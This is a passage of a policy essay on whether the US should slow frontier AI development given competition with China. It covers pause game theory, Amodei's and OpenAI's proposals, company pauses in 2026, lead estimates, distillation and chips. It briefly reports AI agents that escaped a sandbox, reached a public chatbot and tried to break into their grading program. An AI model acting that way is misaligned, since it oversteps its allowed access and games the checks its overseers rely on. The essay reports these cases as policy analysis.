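That is a fair point about bringing a laggard into a pause, but export controls could also help a frontrunner that slows down alone. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.3, a racing laggard had an 18% chance of beating a frontrunner that paused. If export controls widened the gap to 0.5, that chance would fall to about 3% under the same formulas. The controls would also make agreement slightly harder, because the laggard would join a mutual pause only if it rated the harm from a catastrophe above 4.14, up from 3.93. The model does not include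 any resentment the controls might cause in Beijing.

### The American replies

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan within 48 hours, and President Trump rejected it within 72 hours. Trump, his officials and outside commentators have raised several different objections, and an answer to one often would not answer another.

Some versions of the objection concern the value of the lead. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". The New Indian Express points out that in Roussel's model, both remarks correspond to the maximum advantage for the winner, which makes agreement hardest. But they describe how much the United States would lose if China took the lead, not how likely a slowdown is to cause that. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*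 (2026) reports that Trump has also made a claim about that likelihood, using the risk of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules.

Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that pacing need not end Western dominance, because two American companies are far ahead and China is too far behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had already argued that safety measures would set the US back too little to decide the race. That argument is stronger for testing requirements than for a delay of a year or two.

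Another claim is that China would not slow down if America did. This claim was behind Vance's question in 2025 and Trump's suggestion in September that only China would gain from a slowdown. Amodei shares some of this worry, and had written that not building the technology might place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He differs from the administration mainly in thinking that the United States can slow down somewhat without trusting Beijing.

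Trust would matter more for an agreement with China. Amodei's model for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself was SALT, the American–Soviet talks that capped the number of missiles. The New Indian Express replies that satellites could count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can tell whether the AI inside is training its own successor or answering users' questions. This is a serious objection to a speed limit agreed with China, but it has less force against an American law, since evaluators inside American companies could see what the computers were doing.

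Trump also called fears about AI a "hoax", and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers with the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a leading company might well prefer rules that its smaller rivals would find harder to meet.

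A self-interested warning can still be true. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the attacks by OpenAI's agents and reported in August that the agents had also sacrificed copies of themselves to help the group and tried to break into the program that graded them. These findings, which don't depend on Anthropic's claims, show that a company lost control of its agents for a time, though not that a worldwide catastrophe is 6 to 12 months away.

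Someone who believes the danger is a hoax has no reason to slow down even if China stops first, whereas someone who believes it is real but expects China to race might agree to slow down if inspections worked or the US lead were longer. Trump has used both arguments, so it is hard to say whether a credible Chinese offer would change his position.

### Amodei's proposed laws

By the end of November, Democrats had won both houses of Congress and would take control in January, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Any bill could still meet resistance from the White House. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

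1. Companies would assess the risks of a model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. A company would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop more capable ones.
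5. A company whose models passed set levels of capability would have to show that its safeguards had kept up, or the government could stop it from training or using them.

The fourth principle would slow the loop that could lead to an intelligence explosion. If each generation of models needed the one before it, four generations would take eight months to a year longer, which is close to the time Amodei had asked for in September. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models.

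Amodei wanted laws because he did not think voluntary promises were enough. According to InfoCom, he argued that the public would be at risk if even one company broke its promises.

Amodei did not ask Congress to wait for China. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises his answer to the China objection: the United States has other ways to hold China back, must weigh the fear of losing its lead against the need for safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supported three bills on export controls and wanted to cut off remote access from China to data centres. His proposal is therefore a limited form of unilateral restraint that relies on the United States having a lead and protecting it.

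He still opposed a full pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first depends on China. Thezvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If so, his objection to a ban is a realist one that a treaty could meet; otherwise, the China argument does not decide the question for him.

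Amodei's proposals drew criticism from both sides. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, thought slowing down was not enough and wrote, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

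### OpenAI's evolving limits

A few hours after Amodei's post, OpenAI published a post titled *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each set threshold.

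The Statement on Superintelligence would forbid anyone to build superintelligence until the statement's conditions were met, whereas Altman and Brockman would limit how far it could surpass people. They argued that a system too far beyond human understanding could escape human control even if it did what its makers intended. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading company should be willing to say the same.

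They suggested setting the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from having a model reason step by step. OpenAI published its own scores, but outsiders cannot check them. A limit based on scores that two American companies can't reliably compare would be even harder to apply between two rival countries.

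The post also left open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Its main argument for common standards was that companies would not fall behind competitors for taking more precautions if all of them had to meet the same standards.

### Company promises that depend on rivals

AI companies face a smaller version of the problem that realists describe. Each might accept a slower race, but a company that slows down alone could lose customers, staff and investors to rivals that don't, and the companies' written promises reflect this risk.

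In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, under which it might adjust its own requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly. The clause is a poor way to discourage cheating, although it resembles tit-for-tat. Relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would take away some of the rival's advantage, but it would also increase the danger to everyone.

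Anthropic originally promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Roussel's model supports a similar policy, since a frontrunner in the model can reasonably hold back alone only if it is far enough ahead. But Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company may seldom have a large enough lead.

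Anthropic had also offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The criticism applies to any agreement that needs unanimity, because each additional company or country whose refusal would release the others makes the agreement less likely to bind anyone.

### The pauses from August to November 2026

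In practice, both companies held back without waiting for their rivals. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and press reports, including one by the Press Trust of India on OpenAI's September pause. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge amount of data. Reinforcement learning comes later, is less expensive, and trains the model by rewarding good results.

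| Company | Announced | What it stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic | August | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI | September | Other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident that it had additional safeguards |
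| Anthropic | November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI paused because it was alarmed by what its own systems had done. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the August pause followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Before the September pause, an agent had reached a public chatbot during a training task. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had also talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. OpenAI did not wait for one.

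Amodei said that no incident had caused Anthropic's delay. He wanted better security for the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and better alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. It also planned to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make later ones more capable, though Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days.

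None of the pauses stopped all development. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the delay. Anthropic also kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same week OpenAI stopped training, and two more on 9 November.

Neither company has published a measurement of how much its delay set it back. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" but gave no figure. If Anthropic's six-week delay pushed back its later models by the same amount, it would use up 12% to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese models. Anthropic's most informative estimate is about an earlier decision. Amodei wrote in October that holding back a model called Mythos from February to June had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month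 model lead". That was his own judgement, made while defending the company's record.

The stock market's reaction to Anthropic's delay is weak evidence about whether restraint helps rivals. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced the delay, according to Tech Trenches, while *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) cites a CNBC figure of 5% for the day. But index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, and investors had known about the delay since October, when Anthropic disclosed it in its share prospectus and warned that safety measures could slow the company down relative to competitors.

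Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or could confirm when pretraining began. Anthropic is unlikely to have made up its account entirely, since a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk. But the company alone decides when its security is good enough to resume.

### What company pauses can show about states

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic count against a strong version of the realist claim, that competition makes it impossible for anyone to hold back alone. The two companies are close rivals with a great deal of money at stake, yet each held back for weeks at a time. The pauses resemble Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons and Bush's 1991 nuclear cuts, because each company had reasons to stop that didn't depend on what its rivals did. OpenAI needed to contain its agents, and better security for Anthropic's weights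 would also make them harder for competitors to steal.

These short pauses offer much weaker support for a long pause or a taboo. A company that stops for six weeks can restart with its staff, computers and customers in place. The pauses don't show that it could stop for two years without falling behind, or that a government would accept a similar delay if it feared for the country's independence. They also don't show that one company's restraint leads others to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down, but each faced similar dangers and public pressure, so the second might have slowed down even if the first hadn't.

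Amodei can also ask Congress to bind his competitors, and courts could punish those that disobeyed, but no authority could do the same for the United States and China. Governments, unlike companies, can negotiate limits with each other without first asking for an antitrust waiver.

Inspection between countries would probably be hard, judging by AI companies' experience with outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators the same access as an employee. Thezvi reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them everything that promise implies, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. A government would have much stronger reasons to keep a rival's inspectors away from its most advanced AI.

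## What the American lead is worth and what a slowdown would cost it

Amodei wants the United States to use up part of its lead over China to make AI safer. Whether it can do this without giving up too much depends on how long the lead is, how fast a slowdown would shrink it, and what a lead is good for. The last of these is less obvious than Trump's slogan about winning suggests.

### Saving the lead for later

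The best-known case for slowing down late is Aschenbrenner's plan to build a healthy lead and then use part of it to work on safety. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thought the United States could also use that lead to negotiate from strength and oversee the creation of an international safety regime for superintelligence.

His argument for waiting also counts against slowing down early and alone. Researchers will probably learn most about controlling dangerous systems once they have some to study, so a month of delay may be more useful late in the race than early. A government that slows down now uses up months it may need then, and reaches the critical stage with China close behind. A mutual slowdown avoids this problem because it preserves the American lead. Someone can therefore support a treaty and still think a unilateral pause would make catastrophe more likely.

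The argument assumes that China would keep up its pace while America slowed. If Chinese companies rely on American models and methods, they would slow down too, and the gap might shrink only a little. It also assumes that safety work can wait, but some of that work may take years however much money a government spends at the last minute.

Rendall and colleagues think that racing for a lead takes more time away from safety work than the lead can give back. They say developing AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, so a country in a hurry has reason to postpone safety work. Suppose racing brought superintelligence forward by two years and made the American lead six months longer. Even if the government used all of the extra lead for safety work, researchers would have 18 months less for it than if nobody had raced.

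The race could also provoke China. Rendall and colleagues expect it to speed up the automation of warfare, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. They also expect it to make a clash over Taiwan more likely, because a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from there. If the United States reached superintelligence first, it would still have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety regime, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could empower a dictator in the United States.

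Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about whether speed itself is dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the risk of miscalculation is greatest during a long approach to advanced AI, when neither side knows what the other can do. A fast and open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage answers that haste makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security, which he says AI companies are already doing. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but rivals who think the first to finish will dominate the rest have a strong reason to hide their progress.

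### Fearon's doubts about a decisive lead

A lead matters most if the first state to build superintelligence could disarm its rivals. In a chapter of the same volume, James Fearon gives the fullest argument that it could not.

He starts from the fact that nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so the size of the two armies and economies matters much less than it used to. North Korea has about 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. By the same logic, a country that used AI to multiply its wealth and build huge numbers of drones would still find it too dangerous to invade a nuclear-armed rival.

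To escape this, the leading state would need either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's weapons or a defence that stopped them all. A first strike would need an enormous number of things to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Against a near-perfect missile defence, the rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leading state's cities, perhaps along drug-smuggling routes. Fearon adds that some limits apply to any intelligence. If a general picks a plan by flipping a coin in private, no AI can know the result before the order goes out.

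He accepts that these replies fail if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow. But he thinks racing would make little sense in that case either, because no institution could make even one's own government trustworthy with such power. This is awkward for realists, because nuclear deterrence may survive a superintelligence that has limits, and winning may not be safe if it has none. They have to believe in a system strong enough to defeat deterrence but weak enough for a constitution and courts to control.

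Rendall and colleagues are not reassured, and compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something nobody can yet conceive of, but Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, warns that a state might attack a rival's AI programme because it believes that a disarming strike is close, even if such a strike is unrealistic.

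Fearon says he has no considered view on the danger that AI systems might themselves threaten security. His argument therefore implies that leading is worth less, but not that losing control is less dangerous. If he is right, falling behind is less risky for nuclear powers, and the case for slowing down is stronger. His argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, and any country could still lose wealth and influence if a rival took the lead.

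### How long the lead is

Estimates of the American lead range from three months to more than a year. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many tests into one index. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and works out how long ago the best American model was at the same level. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

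*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, calls this a backward-looking gap because it measures how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A forward-looking gap measures how long Chinese developers will need to reach the present American level. The forward-looking gap is the one that matters for a slowdown, but it is a forecast. The two are equal only if China goes on improving as fast as America has.

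Epoch also found that the gap between China and America closely resembles the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed ones. That is because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. Reports often use one gap in place of the other. Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, uses Mozilla's September 2026 estimate that open-weight models are three to six months behind as evidence about China. The substitution is reasonable for now, but it would stop working if a Chinese company kept its best model closed.

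The gap also varies by field. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese models are closest to American ones in programming, so an average across many tests may overstate the American lead in programming and understate it elsewhere.

Another widely quoted figure gives the gap as a percentage rather than a length of time. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that it had "collapsed to 2.7%". The figure compares ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, so the percentage means little. Under the usual formula for these ratings, a 39-point difference means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Ordinary users therefore barely notice the difference, but they may not be asking questions hard enough to reveal it.

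| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best public models on many tests, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* | Best public models on dozens of tests, late 2026 | 6.5 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models and the frontier, September 2026 | 3–6 months |
| ChinaTalk | Public models, plus an allowance for unreleased American ones | About 9 months |

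ChinaTalk's figure is higher because it adds two months, its author's personal estimate, to account for different release delays. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

The lead may have grown since most of these measurements. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that the lead could reach nine months, as the United States restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and American companies made their models harder to copy. The best American model then scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one 47, though a recent change in how the index is calculated accounts for some of the difference. Anthropic thinks closing the loopholes that allow chip access and model copying might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals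 a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* also predicts a lead of years. Both forecasts come from advocates of tighter controls.

### The cost of ordinary safety rules

"Slowing down" can mean anything from filling in forms to stopping work. In 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of the milder kind. The main American bills at the time asked companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help to cause mass casualties. Two nonprofits that did similar tests had budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander allowed $25 million for a large company, about 0.1% of the cost of training a future model. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise this to about 1%, and he added another 1% for the next round of rules.

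He put the American advantage in computing power at ten to one and thought it was worth one to two years. A 2% loss would reduce the advantage to 9.8 to one. If each tenfold increase in the advantage is worth the same amount of time, the lead would shrink by three to six days.

Even if Alexander's estimate was ten times too low, the American lead would shrink by a matter of weeks. But his estimate doesn't cover the proposals of late 2026, which would deliberately slow development. He accepted that stricter rules might one day slow American AI substantially, and that competition with China would then be a relevant objection.

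### Limits on computing power

ChinaTalk's analysis of such a slowdown combines Epoch's gap with figures from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. According to IFP, the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. IFP thinks this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead, based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past. It estimates that China recovers about 6.5 of those months through distillation.

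The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap that Epoch measured, but this doesn't confirm both parts of the estimate, because the result would be the same if computing power were worth ten months and distillation 3.5. ChinaTalk describes the evidence on distillation as scarce and says that IFP relied partly on experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one of these results, described in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. That shows that distillation works, but a small model copying a larger one from the same company is quite different from a national industry copying its rivals' best work.

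ChinaTalk's first scenario limits what companies can use, such as computing power or AI that automates research. Part of the lead would probably survive, because each step up in capability requires several times more computing power. The table estimates how much would remain after a single cut in American computing power. It uses the simplifying assumption that each doubling of the American advantage is worth the same number of months, which is 3.25 on IFP's figures. These estimates are not ChinaTalk's.

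| Computing power kept | Advantage over China | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers half | Lead if it always recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 75% | 12 times | 11.7 months | 5.8 months | 5.2 months |
| 50% | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| 25% | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

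American companies could therefore give up half their computing power and lose between 1.6 and 3.3 months of their lead. But the lead would survive because the cut would do little to slow AI, delaying American progress by only about three months on these figures. To gain the extra year that Amodei wanted, the companies would have to give up about 92% of their computing power, and their lead over China would shrink to about one month even before any distillation.

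### Holding models back

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but wait longer to release each model. Chinese developers can't train on a model's outputs until they can use it. If copying gains them about six months and the American companies delay release by six more, the balance may hardly change.

Suppose the best American model inside a company is two months ahead of the best public one and nine months ahead of China's best. American companies then start waiting six months longer to release each model. If the delay doesn't slow Chinese developers, they stay nine months behind the internal models but are only one month behind the public ones. If it does slow them, because they learn less from American releases, they fall further behind the internal models. Either way, the United States keeps the lead that matters most for security, but its companies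 risk losing customers to Chinese models that look nearly as good as the public American ones.

But this kind of delay doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, as ChinaTalk points out. It gives testers more time before the public can misuse a model. It protects much less against loss of control, which could happen while a company is using the model internally. The OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox in the summer of 2026 had not been released.

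### How much China depends on copying

Both scenarios would shrink the American lead less if Chinese progress relies on American progress. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper puts the gap at three to six months, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told it that the gap could almost double without distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. Khan's estimate agrees with IFP's but may not be independent, since Khan has also written for the institute.

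Other researchers think people overrate distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from the best models can quickly get a new model started at reasoning, but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain what Chinese developers have achieved.

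If they are right, a slowdown would hold China back less. But computing power would then also have to matter less than IFP thinks. China is only about seven months behind with a sixteenth of the computing power, so if copying contributed nothing, a sixteenfold advantage would give a lead of seven months rather than 13. Halving American computing power would then shorten the lead and slow AI by less than two months each.

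American companies are also trying to stop the copying, whether or not they slow down. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. ChinaTalk notes that a company can hide a model's reasoning but not the code it writes or the tools it uses, which are what a developer needs to train a programming model. CNAS (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, warns that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's skills, others can copy them from that developer's models. If the defences hold despite these weaknesses, the American lead should grow, and China would lose less from a slowdown because it would already be copying less.

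Copying may also limit how far China can get. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said that copying Claude could close the gap but would make it difficult to "truly surpass" the Americans. A slowdown that left Chinese companies with less to copy might push more of them to do original research, which would hurt them at first and could help them later.

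Distillation is only one of the ways that followers benefit from a leader's work, so ChinaTalk uses the word "drafting", from the way a cyclist saves effort by riding behind another. Followers also pick up ideas from publications and gossip, and buy training data that has become cheap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small group of academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Knowing that something can be done may be enough to make others try, as with the Mike test in York's account of the hydrogen bomb. If American labs advanced more slowly, they would give away fewer such hints.

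### Chips and theft

The 16-to-one advantage could change quickly, because much of China's computing power comes from American chips. In late 2026 the advantage seemed to be growing. Tom's Hardware reported that the Chinese company Zhipu had allegedly postponed releases after losing access to rented chips. On 16 November, Washington said it would restrict chip sales further, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

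A change of policy could undo this. In 2025 Alexander cited an IFP projection in which selling advanced chips to China would reduce the American advantage in newly added computing power to about two to one. If the overall advantage fell from 16 to one to two to one, the lead would shrink by nearly ten months on the assumptions used above. American companies would have to give up seven-eighths of their computing power to lose as much. Anyone concerned mainly with the lead should therefore worry at least as much about chip exports as about a slowdown of a few months. Alexander complained that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules supported the exports.

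The effect of theft on the lead is harder to measure in months. If China stole the weights of the best American model, it would close most of the gap at once, however fast American companies were working, though it would still need chips to run the model and improve on it. Holding models back for longer would give spies more time to steal them before they went out of date. But a company can use a delay to improve its security, as Anthropic said it was doing in November, and a month spent that way may protect more of the lead than it uses up.

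### A slowdown lasting years

The length of the delay matters more than any of these details. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States so closely. The effect of a delay would therefore fall between two limits. Either China keeps up its present pace from seven months behind, or it loses every benefit of following and drops to 13.5 months behind, then continues at the same pace.

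| Delay to American progress | If China keeps its present pace | If China loses all benefit from following |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | US ahead by 4 months | US ahead by 10.5 months |
| 6 months | US ahead by 1 month | US ahead by 7.5 months |
| 12 months | China ahead by 5 months | US ahead by 1.5 months |
| 24 months | China ahead by 17 months | China ahead by 10.5 months |

The result would probably lie between the two columns, because Chinese companies would keep what they had already learned and could go on copying frontier models, which would be advancing more slowly. The United States could delay for six months and keep its lead under either assumption. A one-year delay, the lower end of what Amodei hoped for, would risk losing it. A two-year delay would eliminate the lead in both columns, unless China slowed down for some other reason or export controls held it back much further.

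A taboo would last longer still. Alexander thought China expected to take about ten years to catch up in chipmaking, so the American advantage in computing power wouldn't last forever. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. By then, the size of the American lead at the start of the pause would hardly matter.

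### When AI speeds up its own development

In all these figures, a month represents the same amount of progress whenever it comes. That will stop being true if AI makes research much faster. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the American government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research.

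Suppose research goes three times as fast once AI reaches a certain level, and the United States reaches that level seven months before China. In those seven months it makes as much progress as it would have made in 21 months at the old rate. If an earlier slowdown had cut the lead to one month, the United States would make only three months' worth of progress before China's research sped up too. This is the strongest reason to think a small loss of lead now could become a large one later, and it fits Aschenbrenner's advice to save the lead until the end.

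Yet developers would also find it hardest to keep control during this period, and a limit would do the most for safety then. If the United States alone refused to let AI speed up its research, China would reach the same level seven months later, begin advancing three times as fast as the United States, and catch up after another three and a half months. An American limit on automated research could therefore last about ten months before the United States lost its lead, and a longer one would require China to accept a limit too.

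## Whether China would reciprocate, and how restraint can be made conditional

Any American limit on automated research lasting longer than that would need a matching Chinese limit. Whether Beijing would agree depends on what it wants from AI. Most of the evidence consists of speeches, newspaper articles and summit statements, which are easy to make and so are weaker evidence than the two governments' actions.

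### Signs that China would exploit a pause

Alibaba's superintelligence roadmap is the clearest statement of ambition from a Chinese company. Eddie Wu announced it in a September 2025 speech, in which he described a final stage where AI would improve itself and surpass people. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* notes that many Californian techno-optimists could have given the same speech, and that it largely avoided how people would live with such systems or survive them. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu had a commercial reason to talk this way, but American executives have similar reasons and are spending heavily to build what they describe.

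Chinese state media have treated American calls for a slowdown as a trick. Qi (2026) reported in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, that Amodei and the officials who opposed him both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told the paper that no company would really slow down and that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running." Ma was partly wrong, since OpenAI had paused some of its training the month before. But Amodei asked for tighter chip controls in the same essay in which he asked for a slowdown, so a Chinese reader could reasonably see containment in it. If Chinese officials share Ma's view, they would respond to American restraint much as Sakharov thought Stalin's government would have.

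Arms control may also appeal less to Beijing than to Washington. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion piece in Townhall, describes an exchange between its writer and a Chinese counterpart. The writer said that the superpowers had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination, and the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one remark by an unnamed person, but it fits Grieco's point that a state can fear an agreement even if its partner keeps every promise.

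Each government also has grounds to accuse the other of bad faith. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models, and Anthropic had earlier accused Beijing of using Claude to automate parts of an espionage operation. According to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), both countries are testing how well the best models can attack computer systems, possibly to use them against each other.

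### Signs that China might hold back

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has argued that the story of a race to superintelligence is largely American. Rendall and colleagues, citing a 2026 paper he wrote with three co-authors, say this story has taken hold in the United States. One of their examples is a commission that advises Congress on China, which in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. If American officials race because they believe China is racing, they could lead China to race in response.

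Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the United States treats AI as an arms race or a sprint to a finish line, while China increasingly competes to spread useful products and get other countries to build on its technology. Many countries can gain from that kind of competition at once. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a growing argument among Chinese technologists and officials that large language models are not the most strategic path for AI, but it calls the argument self-serving and is unsure whether China chose a different strategy or was forced into one. If China is neglecting frontier models for lack of chips, it might change course as soon as it has enough of them. In the Council's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls it "complete BS" that China would keep going and win if America slowed down.

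Some influential people in China also worry about losing control. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026, the AI researcher Zeng Yi said that the risk of AI replacing people and driving them to extinction had always existed, and that people must not forget their responsibility to control it (观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026)). In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an article on threats to human survival. Days before Qi's article about containment, even the Global Times reported a warning by three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026)).

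President Xi Jinping has said that AI should be "always under human control". According to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, Xi called in the summer for more laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. But a country that is behind has a reason to recommend caution whether or not it is sincere, because caution slows the frontrunner most. Xi's statements are therefore consistent with both fear of superintelligence and a desire for time to catch up.

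### The summits of 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* calls the launch of new institutions one of the summit's less noticed achievements. By the time Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

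Trump played down what the Washington summit would produce on AI. He said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi, by contrast, said publicly that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*.

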